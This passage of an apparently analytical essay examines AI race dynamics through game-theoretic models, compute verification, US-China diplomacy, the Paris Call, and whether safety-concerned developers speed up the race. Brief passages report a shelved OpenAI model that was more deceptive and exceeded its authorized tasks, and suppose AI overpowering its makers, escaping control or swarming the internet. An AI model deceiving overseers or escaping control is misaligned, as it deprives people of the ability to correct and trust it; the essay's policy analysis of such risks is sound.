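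B would still prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, which it values at only 57. It would sign an agreement, but would then be tempted to cheat. Inspectors might catch a secret project early enough for the other country to start building too. If the chance of that is above about 39 percent, B does better by keeping the agreement. For a government that saw no risk at all, the chance would have to be above 50 percent. Good inspection can therefore partly replace a shared belief in the danger.

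If B thought that holding back was worth only 50, it would prefer the mutual race at 57 and have no interest in a treaty. Many people who oppose slowing down see the choice this way, so they face no dilemma.

The table also assumes that a second builder adds no risk, although racing usually means spending less on safety. If the risk is 30 percent with one builder, a second would have to raise it above 53 percent before A did better by letting B build alone.

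### The most optimistic developer decides

A bad outcome can occur without rivalry. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) consider several people who all want what is best for everyone and can each take some action alone. If each follows her own judgment, the group will act too often, because only one person has to overestimate the benefits for the action to happen.

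Suppose building a certain system would be harmful, with a value of −1. Each developer estimates that value with an independent random error, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and builds the system if the estimate is above zero. A lone developer would build it 16 percent of the time. With several developers, whether it gets built depends on the most optimistic estimate, so the chance rises to 58 percent with five developers and 82 percent with ten.

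The calculation assumes that the developers make their errors independently. If all five made the same error, the figure would go back to 16 percent. AI developers' errors are probably partly correlated. Only a few organizations can afford to build at the frontier, which limits how many could make the error, but people who expect disaster seldom start AI companies.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage people from acting alone in such cases. If the five developers went by majority vote, they would build the harmful system only 3 percent of the time, and if they averaged their estimates, about 1 percent of the time. Giving each of them a veto would be even safer, but if the system were actually worth +1, at least one of the five would wrongly veto it 58 percent of the time.

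A developer can also correct for the curse without asking anyone. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, starts from a similar problem in auctions, where the winner may have paid too much because everyone else valued the item less. A sensible bidder allows for this by bidding lower. In the example, if each of the five developers built only when its estimate was above 0.83, rather than above zero, the chance that any of them built the harmful system would fall back to 16 percent. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* likewise argues that the curse does less harm to people who take their own fallibility into account.

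*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting. This is a good objection when the action is easy to undo, or when the majority has a stake in the status quo. For example, an employee who publishes evidence her company had hidden is acting unilaterally, and most people would want her to. The objection is much weaker for superintelligence, because nobody could correct the mistake afterwards.

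The curse and the race also make each other worse. If one optimist starts building, the other four have a reason to follow, even though they still think the project is a mistake.

### How much safety a race destroys

Most developers in a race don't choose simply between building and stopping. They choose how careful to be. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, made the first formal model of that choice for AI. It has four parts:

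1. Each of *n* teams has some level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1.
2. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI. When *μ* is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.
3. The winner's AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
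4. Success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Each team then picks the safety level that suits it best, given what the others do. Suppose no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself. Cutting safety by a small amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But in the 1 in *n* cases where the team would have won anyway, the cut adds *ε* to the chance of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at full safety if that value is above 1.

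If each team knows only its own skill *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1, so less skilled teams take fewer safety precautions.

If everyone's skill is public, only the gap between the best two teams matters. Suppose losing is as bad as a disaster and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the runner-up could overtake it by going just below 0.5, and would do so because a disaster is no worse for it than losing. The leader can secure its win only by lowering its own safety to 0.3. It then wins, as it would have if both teams had been careful, but with a 70 percent chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level is the gap divided by the enmity.

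With *μ* set at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody's skill known | Each team knows its own | Everyone's skill public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity raise the risk. Surprisingly, so does more information about the teams' skill. A team that doesn't know anyone's skill, including its own, has to set its level of safety for the average case, whereas teams that know they are close have a reason to cut safety to get ahead. An exception is when skill matters little and enmity is low. Making everyone's skill public is then safer than letting each team know only its own.

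The leading AI companies are close to the public case. They publish test scores, sell access to their systems and are often only months apart. In the model, knowing how capable a rival is raises the danger, but secrecy would make it harder for the companies to trust each other, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge. An inspector could confirm that a company is obeying a limit without revealing how capable it is. The model also excludes agreements between teams, and it assumes that every team knows exactly how much danger each cut in safety adds, so teams cannot disagree about the risk.

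### Winning a race that was worth starting

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that even those with a good reason to race have stronger reasons against racing than for it. The usual reason for racing is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. This would require the system to improve too suddenly for rivals to keep up and to defeat even nuclear deterrence.

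If an American AI system could overpower a nuclear state, China or Russia would have reason to see the project as a threat to their existence, and might attack the data centers and chip factories before it was finished. The system could also overpower its makers if they lost control of it, which would be most likely during a sudden leap in ability. If they kept control, a few people would have more power than any democracy could check. A country with an 80 percent chance of getting past each of these three dangers would have only a 51 percent chance of getting past all of them, even if it won the race.

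Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, their term for an assurance game. They take no position on how likely loss of control is, so people who disagree about extinction risk can still use their argument. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

But the argument assumes that governments are rational and well informed about what superintelligence could do. A government that expects a large but ordinary advantage, like a better economy and better weapons, has a weaker reason to race and much less reason to fear a preemptive attack. *Against racing to AGI* disputes that winning would bring a decisive advantage. Without such an advantage, governments have less reason to race, but also less of the fear that makes restraint attractive in *The Manhattan Trap*.

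Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how afraid governments would have to be. In their model, a country that races has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, while one that pauses has none but is less likely to win. A safe victory is worth 1, and a catastrophe costs both countries *C*. If two countries are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and there is little doubt about what it takes to build superintelligence, the formulas give three results:

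- If *C* is below about 1.6, both race.
- If *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, they can settle on either a mutual pause or a race, depending on trust.
- If *C* is above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

Most governments would surely consider the death of all their citizens more than nine times as bad as victory is good. So in this model, whether they believe the 15 percent figure matters most.

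When one country is far ahead, it may pause while its rival races, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". Suppose the leader would win 90 percent of the time if both made the same choice. It would pause once *C* was above about 1, even if its rival raced, but the rival would keep racing until *C* was above 3.7, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. American officials who fear that China would exploit a pause are worried about something like this. If the loser kept 30 percent of the value of winning, the thresholds would fall, and evenly matched countries could sustain a mutual pause from a *C* of about 0.8. A promise to share the benefits of AI could therefore partly substitute for a treaty.

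The model's assumptions favor pausing, because a country that pauses can still build superintelligence later with no risk. The model also does not yet include differing beliefs about the danger, which may be the main obstacle to a pause. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried, and cite the open letters of 2023, opinion polls, the first AI safety summit and the safety institutes that followed. These are good evidence that the public and many officials took the subject more seriously, but poor evidence about the few people who would decide whether to pause, one of whom said in September 2026 that he had no concerns about extinction.

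### What inspectors would have to check

To verify that nobody is building superintelligence, inspectors would have to know where the chips are, what the data centers that house them can do, and what training runs take place there.

**Chips** are probably the easiest to track. Frontier AI needs huge numbers of them, and only a few factories make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could count chips as they leave the factory and later check that they are where their owners say. Chips bought before the counting began would be harder to find. China is making more of its own chips, and Meituan has already trained a successful model on Chinese chips. A count would therefore need China's cooperation.

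Large data centers are hard to hide. A hundred thousand chips like Nvidia's H100 use about as much electricity as 100,000 American homes, and satellites can photograph the construction, the power lines and the cooling equipment. A thousand chips use about as much as a large office building and could be hidden inside one.

Training runs are the hardest part of a slowdown to monitor, because the same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions or simulate the weather, and outsiders can't see which they are doing. Inspectors could require developers to save copies of a model at intervals during training, then rerun randomly chosen stretches to check that the developers' records are accurate. But developers and governments would worry about inspectors stealing their secrets.

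MIRI's draft treaty sets the limit at 10<sup>24</sup> operations. An H100 performs roughly 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second during training, so sixteen hidden chips would need about five years to reach the limit, while a thousand would need only a month. Inspectors could therefore tolerate many small gaps in their records but not a single medium-sized one. Each gap would also become more dangerous every year as algorithms improved.

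Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful. They expect a superintelligence project to be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to tell apart from civilian AI, and they say verification has worked under those conditions before. Those conditions would hold for a secret government project, but they don't hold for the companies now at the frontier, which sell one model to millions of people while using the same kind of hardware to train the next.

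Inspection doesn't have to be perfect, since in the first example a 50 percent chance of detection was enough even for a government that saw no danger. But inspectors have to catch a violation in time for others to respond. If a secret project could go from ordinary AI to superintelligence in a few weeks, inspections every six months would be of little use.

### What Beijing and Washington have said

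In a September 2026 essay calling for a slowdown, Dario Amodei asked the US government to cooperate with China on pacing while continuing to restrict China's access to advanced chips. These requests are hard to reconcile. According to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), he warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. Two days later, Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance, and that all parties should work together. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also denied China the computing power to work at the frontier.

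*Racing to the Precipice* gives some support to Amodei's reasoning. In its model, a leader with a bigger lead can be safer, but the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. If chip controls double both America's lead and the enmity, safety does not change.

Neither reply from Beijing rejected a slowdown as such. China's leader, Xi Jinping, has called for a global framework for governing AI, and the head of the Ministry of State Security wants a system for managing its security risks set up faster. These statements may reflect real concern, but a country that is behind would also make them to gain time or better access to chips. Roussel and colleagues mention that Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, has announced a roadmap toward superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The plan shows that at least one large Chinese developer intends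 to compete, but not what it would do if Beijing and Washington agreed to stop.

Later that month, Xi visited Washington and the two governments agreed to hold regular talks and open a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American announcement, which refers to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and the Chinese one, which refers to an "AI Dialogue". Donald Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the American name makes the agreement sound like more of a breakthrough than it is.

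On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The two sides made no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

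Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That agreement could help prevent an accidental war, but it doesn't limit how powerful either country's AI may become.

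An incident channel could still affect a race. In an assurance game, each side needs evidence about what the other fears. Washington would learn more about Chinese beliefs from a Chinese report that a model had escaped its developers' control than from a speech. But a government might keep quiet about such an incident, because reporting it would reveal how capable its models are.

### What the Paris Call commits its signers to

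On November 9, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. In the full text, published by Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), governments, researchers and developers promise to create a common framework for testing frontier models, publish the results that aren't sensitive, and share information about serious incidents. The governments also promise whistleblowers secure channels and protection from retaliation.

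The developers' one promise that bears directly on slowing down is to build fail-safe mechanisms to shut down the models under their control, including during training and internal use. This would cover unreleased prototypes like the one involved in the Hugging Face break-in. But the declaration doesn't specify when a developer should shut a model down. It calls for outside testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and sets no deadlines or shared limits on risk. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the agreement lacks teeth.

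Sources differ on who signed the declaration. The Dutch government lists nine countries, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies a day after the meeting. The United States, China, Google and Meta were not on either list, although Bessent took part in the discussions. Without them, the race would go on much as before even if the signers kept every promise. The declaration may be more useful for verification, since countries that later want to limit AI will need agreed tests and a common definition of an incident.

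### Whether coordination will fail

One reason for pessimism is that the most important players may believe racing is their best choice. Trump says that "whoever wins AI, wins". If he means it, he either has the prisoner's dilemma preferences in the example or thinks a race is worth having, and Xi has little reason to trust him to hold back. The US also keeps tightening its chip controls while it talks about safety, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think the newest controls could strain the truce between the two countries.

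Arms control is also slow. The United States and the Soviet Union first limited their nuclear missiles in 1972, 27 years after Hiroshima, while AI companies think they may be close to automating their own research. Countries can also break the treaties they sign. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1970s and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons program in history. When anthrax leaked from the program in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the Soviet government blamed tainted meat. A country that cheated on an AI agreement would stand to gain far more than the Soviet Union did from anthrax. Even if both superpowers complied, a third country or a company with a better algorithm could still go ahead, and by the logic of the unilateralist's curse it would probably be the one that most underestimated the danger.

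These are good reasons to doubt that anyone will sign a global halt in the next year or two, but weaker reasons to think coordination is impossible. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, but the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles did, and under it two governments that deeply distrusted each other destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. Frontier AI is harder to count than missiles because the chips have so many peaceful uses, but much easier to count than germs. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev could sign the missile treaty without agreeing on how likely a nuclear war was, as long as each thought that the deal was better than the arms race and that the other side couldn't easily cheat.

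Third countries are more a future problem than a current one, since most frontier developers are in the United States and China. The American government could also slow the race among its own companies without a treaty, which would remove the pressure they put on one another, though not the pressure from China.

Beliefs can also change quickly. If cheating remained undetectable, a government that put the risk at 5 percent would have to raise its estimate above 20 percent for mutual restraint to be stable, and a frightening incident might cause that overnight. But inspections take years to set up, so a government that became frightened before they were in place would have to rely on trust. A concerned developer could help now by opening its own data centers to inspectors so they can learn which methods work. To the Chinese government, a company that calls AI an extinction risk while building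 it as fast as it can looks much like one that wants to win the race, so opening its data centers would also give foreign governments better evidence of what it believes than its essays do.

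## What concerned developers have done

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly, and that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post had more than 150 million views within two days.

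People who race while concerned ask the public to believe that their concern is sincere and that taking part lowers the risk. Their concern could easily be sincere even if taking part does not lower the risk, so each claim needs its own evidence.

### What Coxon gave up, and who agreed with him

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he therefore had nothing to gain from talking up the company's value, though he still owns shares in OpenAI. His accusation against Anthropic is mostly a prediction. He said he had not seen the company compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected it to, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners.

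Evan Hubinger replied the same night that Coxon was right, and gave his own estimate of more than 10 percent within a decade. Axios reported that Samuel Marks added that, in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior people see the unreleased models, so the evidence inside the companies may be alarming, but a company founded by worried people may also tend to promote worried people. Marks was describing his colleagues from memory, and nobody has published a survey of them by rank.

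People from other companies also expressed support. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI didn't know what probability to give literal extinction, but thought that at the current pace humanity would need luck to avoid all the bad outcomes. Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June, said his day job had been to work out how to stop AI from killing everyone. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) collected these posts and asked why their writers had taken so long.

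Some people outside the companies agreed. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, wrote that recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk, according to Constantin. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI, told the BBC that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable". Their support shows that the concern isn't confined to AI companies' employees. But both had published estimates of 10 percent or more long before September, so their support adds little to what was known about the size of the risk.

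Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, objected that Coxon offered no documents, named no project that should be shut down and proposed no law. This is a serious gap in a charge of irresponsibility, which should include examples. It matters less for the claim about what his colleagues believe, because several of them confirmed it under their own names within a day.

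### Whether the warnings are marketing

Critics who accuse the companies of hyping the danger for profit are assuming that the companies believe less than they say.

Philip Ball argues that the industry has exploited old stories about intelligent machines and the public's awe of clever men to set the terms of the debate. If AI is so dangerous because only geniuses could have made it, developers who warn about it are also flattering themselves. But Ball adds that they "now seem to believe this myth themselves". He complains that journalists defer to these developers, which would be a fair complaint even if the developers were all sincere.

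Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, says that Anthropic has used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. She thinks the company has focused on possible catastrophes since its first safety policy and neglected the harm its chatbot could do now. Such neglect would be a reason to distrust the company's priorities, but it doesn't show that anyone there is pretending to fear extinction. A company that only wanted a reputation for safety would probably have talked about less frightening risks.

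Conduct helps distinguish belief from marketing only if one would make it much more likely than the other. A chief executive's speech about extinction is poor evidence because either could motivate it. Leaving before your shares vest is much better evidence. Suppose that 2 percent of employees who sincerely fear extinction would do that, but only 0.1 percent of those who are pretending. If you began by thinking that sincerity and pretence were equally likely, a resignation like Coxon's should make you about 95 percent sure that he is sincere. An employee's decision to stay is almost no evidence, because nearly everyone stays in either case, and it should lower your confidence in her sincerity only from 50 percent to 49.5. These percentages are invented, but critics who treat staying as proof of pretence would be wrong even if the exact figures were different.

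Statements that developers made before they had products to sell are also useful evidence. In a 2011 interview, three years before Google bought DeepMind, its co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of human extinction from badly made AI at maybe 5 percent, maybe 50. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public years later in a lawsuit. Altman did have a motive for writing it, since he wanted Musk's money and knew that Musk feared AI, but neither he nor Legg had a chatbot to advertise.

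Coxon says that executives soften their language for the press and sound more afraid in private. If their warnings were a marketing campaign, they would sound more afraid in public than in private. Outsiders have only his and his colleagues' word for this, but Congress could check. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has endorsed the idea. Internal messages would be better evidence of what executives believe than anything they publish.

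Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would burn his shares "in a heartbeat" for a 1 percent higher chance of surviving. Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would still say so once the company went public. Nobody can offer him that exact trade, so he can say this without giving up any shares. But employees who can sell their shares could do something close to it by giving much of their wealth to groups that campaign for a slowdown, or by paying for safety research that their employer doesn't control. If very few of them did, it would be reasonable to conclude that they were less frightened than Thomas believes, or that they don't think money can buy much safety.

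The evidence strongly suggests that the researchers who spoke up in September were sincere. It is weaker for the companies, where thousands of people with different beliefs and a duty to shareholders make decisions together.

### Sincere people can misjudge the harm they do

Motivated reasoning means reaching the conclusion you want by scrutinizing the evidence for it less than the evidence against it. People usually don't notice they are doing it, so a completely honest person can do it.

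*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) describes an experiment that shows how easily taking a side can bias people's judgment. Pairs of students played the two sides in a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. They all read the same testimony and privately guessed how much a judge had awarded, with a bonus for being close. When students knew their side before reading, the plaintiffs' guesses were about $18,500 higher than the defendants', and 28 percent of the pairs failed to settle. When they learned their side only after reading, the gap was about $7,000 and 6 percent failed to settle. The bias appeared even though the students had belonged to their side for less than an hour and could earn money for accuracy.

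Someone who takes a job at a frontier developer has a side before she spends years reading the evidence. This may not bias her estimate of the total risk much, since many of her colleagues share it and nobody there thinks less of her for being afraid. She is more tempted to misjudge her company's marginal effect, meaning how much it speeds up the race, how likely it is to lead, and how much safer the world would be if it led.

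The company in the earlier example adds 4 points of risk by acceleration, has a 30 percent chance of leading and would remove 10 points if it led, so it makes the world 1 point more dangerous. If its staff misjudged each number by a fifth in the direction they would like, they would think it adds 3.2 points, has a 36 percent chance of leading and would remove 12 points if it led. None of these three errors is big enough for a colleague to notice, but together they would lead the staff to conclude that the company makes the world about 1.1 points safer.

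Coxon described something like this when he told Mills that people at Anthropic sometimes show "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helps justify pushing ahead. A developer who thinks the worst of its rivals will overestimate how much good it does by beating them. A job candidate could partly protect herself from such bias by writing down her estimates before she gets an offer, much as the students judged better when they read the file first.

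### How much speed they have added

People who feared AI founded or inspired several of the companies now racing to build it. Altman said in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, because he got many people interested in it, helped DeepMind get funding and played an important part in the decision to start OpenAI. At OpenAI, Dario Amodei led the work on GPT-3, which convinced much of the industry that making models bigger would keep improving them. He then left to found a competitor. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, left in 2024 and started a company called Safe Superintelligence.

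This record makes it very hard to believe that concerned developers haven't sped up AI at all. It is hard to say by how much, because someone else might have found a year or two later that bigger models work, and Google already had the people and the computers. Anthropic held back the first Claude in 2022, and OpenAI set off the boom anyway by releasing ChatGPT that November. If Anthropic had released Claude first, the boom might have started half a year sooner. This suggests that one company's choice could shift events by months, though the field was less crowded then than it is now.

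The best recent evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal performance data, computing budgets and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) summarizes the results in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and growth in computing power did not explain the speedup. METR tentatively guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80 percent of it.

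The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Most of the tasks had clear right answers, unlike much of real research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take METR's central figures to mean that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. That put Anthropic five months ahead of "AI 2027", a scenario that many readers had thought alarmist. All of the forecasters now expect AI that could replace a company's whole research staff to arrive in 2027.

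Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could "accelerate other AI developers". A company worried about the race would want to keep such information from its rivals, but so would a company that only wanted to win, so the redactions don't help us decide which kind Anthropic is. Giving METR access is better evidence of good faith, because Anthropic could have refused. METR calls the access unprecedented, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

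Anthropic's own reports have been less convincing. In May, METR (2026) found that the automated research section of the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold Anthropic had set.

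A related threshold in Anthropic's safety policy applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. Anthropic had told investors that it might imminently meet the threshold. In an amended securities filing on November 10, it said that it had done so on the basis of what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

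The company was slower than its reviewers to see the acceleration, but an ordinary failure of foresight explains this at least as well as motivated reasoning does. METR's own team had no stake in the matter, and Mowshowitz was surprised to find that they had not expected substantial acceleration either.

METR measured how fast Anthropic is moving, not how much Anthropic speeds up the race. If OpenAI and Google are automating their research just as quickly, dangerous AI might arrive only a month later without Anthropic. If they are copying its methods and working harder to keep up with it, the difference might be six months. METR's results are compatible with both. If two more years of work would halve a 20 percent risk, as supposed earlier, a one-month delay would lower the risk by about 0.4 percentage points and a six-month delay by 2.5.

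### Research and rules that rivals took up

Safety research has also spread from one developer to another. The most successful example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favors the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano, Legg and Amodei, published an influential version in 2017 as a step toward safer AI. Every major developer now uses the method or a descendant of it. But it also turned rambling language models into assistants that people would pay for, and ChatGPT would hardly have succeeded without it. No one knows whether the method lowered the risk of extinction on balance.

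Some research into the inner workings of models is more likely to have helped. In 2023 Anthropic published a way of breaking a small model's internal activity into patterns that people can interpret, and within a year OpenAI and Google DeepMind had applied similar techniques to larger models. This work didn't make anyone's product much more attractive, but it also hasn't yet allowed anyone to certify that a frontier model is safe.

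Rivals also copied policies. In September 2023, Anthropic announced that it would pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. This is the best evidence that a concerned company can start a "race to the top", although some competitors may already have been planning such policies.

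Supporting a law is a harder test of concern, because a company can't quietly drop a law. In 2024 a California bill called SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and made it easier to sue those that didn't. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments that weakened it, got many of them, and then told the governor that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Musk supported it even though it would have covered xAI. More than a hundred current and former employees of the leading companies signed a letter in its favor, many against their employer's position, but the governor vetoed it.

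On this evidence, concerned people inside the companies were somewhat more willing to accept binding rules than the companies were, and Anthropic was more willing than its largest rivals. The state laws that Anthropic later helped pass are milder and mostly require disclosure. They may prevent some carelessness, but nobody has measured how much risk they remove.

### What the companies have paid for caution

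In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense for the company to make unilateral commitments while competitors were racing ahead.

The reasoning is familiar from the race models and may well be correct. But the old promise mattered only because it applied when keeping it would hurt the company, and the company gave it up as that time approached. Loosened promises can also spread from company to company, as the original ones did. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which weaker commitments speed up development, and faster development gives everyone a reason to weaken them further. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered a July report on the trend. According to the report, companies that once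 broadly prohibited military work now also take it. The French developer Mistral complained that the report penalized companies that, like Mistral, let customers build in their own safety controls.

OpenAI has made a more visible sacrifice. In late September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, as Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to tasks it was authorized to do. OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons for the decision, since customers don't want a deceptive assistant, but the decision at least showed that a failed alignment test can stop a product. The sacrifice was modest, though, because OpenAI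 released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about a month after GPT-6.1 Astra was due.

Both chief executives had called for slower development earlier in September. Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards, according to ABC11. Altman wanted companies to start coordinating on safety without waiting for legislation. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 before the end of the month, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November.

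Those releases don't make the calls insincere, because both men were asking for everyone to slow down together, and a company usually finishes training a model well before releasing it. A fairer test is whether either company has voluntarily slowed training. StanislavKrym's post reports that Amodei declared a six-week pause in pretraining. On the supposition above, the pause would be worth about 0.6 points if it delayed dangerous AI by the full six weeks. It would be worth much less if researchers spent the time improving existing models in other ways, or if a rival was going to build dangerous AI first anyway.

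A cautious company also has to employ people who may say unwelcome things. On October 9 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

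Without the messages, outsiders can't tell which account is closer to the truth. Even if OpenAI is right about its policies, safety staff will probably be more careful about what they tell outside evaluators, who depend on them. *What could be more topical on the EAF* alleges that Anthropic used concealed clauses in severance agreements to stop former employees from criticizing it, and that it backed off only after the public condemned OpenAI for something similar.

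On November 18 a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) names Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark among the signers, who ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development. The center counted more than a thousand signatures within a week.

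Anthropic had already answered much the same charge from Coxon. A spokesperson told City AM (*Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*) that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the "unprecedented risks". The company pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its safety policy on when to slow down, which by then no longer included the unilateral promise.

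The statement and the reply can both be true, because a company can have better safeguards than its competitors and still be unsafe if it is taking part in a dangerous race. But to show that Anthropic should not exist, its critics would have to compare it with whoever would be leading in its place, and the statement doesn't include that comparison.

### What Anthropic would have to achieve

Of the quantities in the case for taking part, the chance of leading is the easiest to estimate. Anthropic is one of about three companies at the front, so something between 20 and 40 percent is reasonable. The speed it adds is almost certainly more than zero, but could be anything from a few weeks to half a year or more. Dividing the added risk by the chance of leading gives the number of points by which the company would have to cut the risk, if it led, just to break even:

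| Dangerous AI arrives sooner by | Added risk | Needed if 20% likely to lead | Needed if 40% likely to lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.4 points | 2.1 points | 1.0 point |
| 3 months | 1.25 points | 6.3 points | 3.1 points |
| 6 months | 2.5 points | 12.5 points | 6.3 points |

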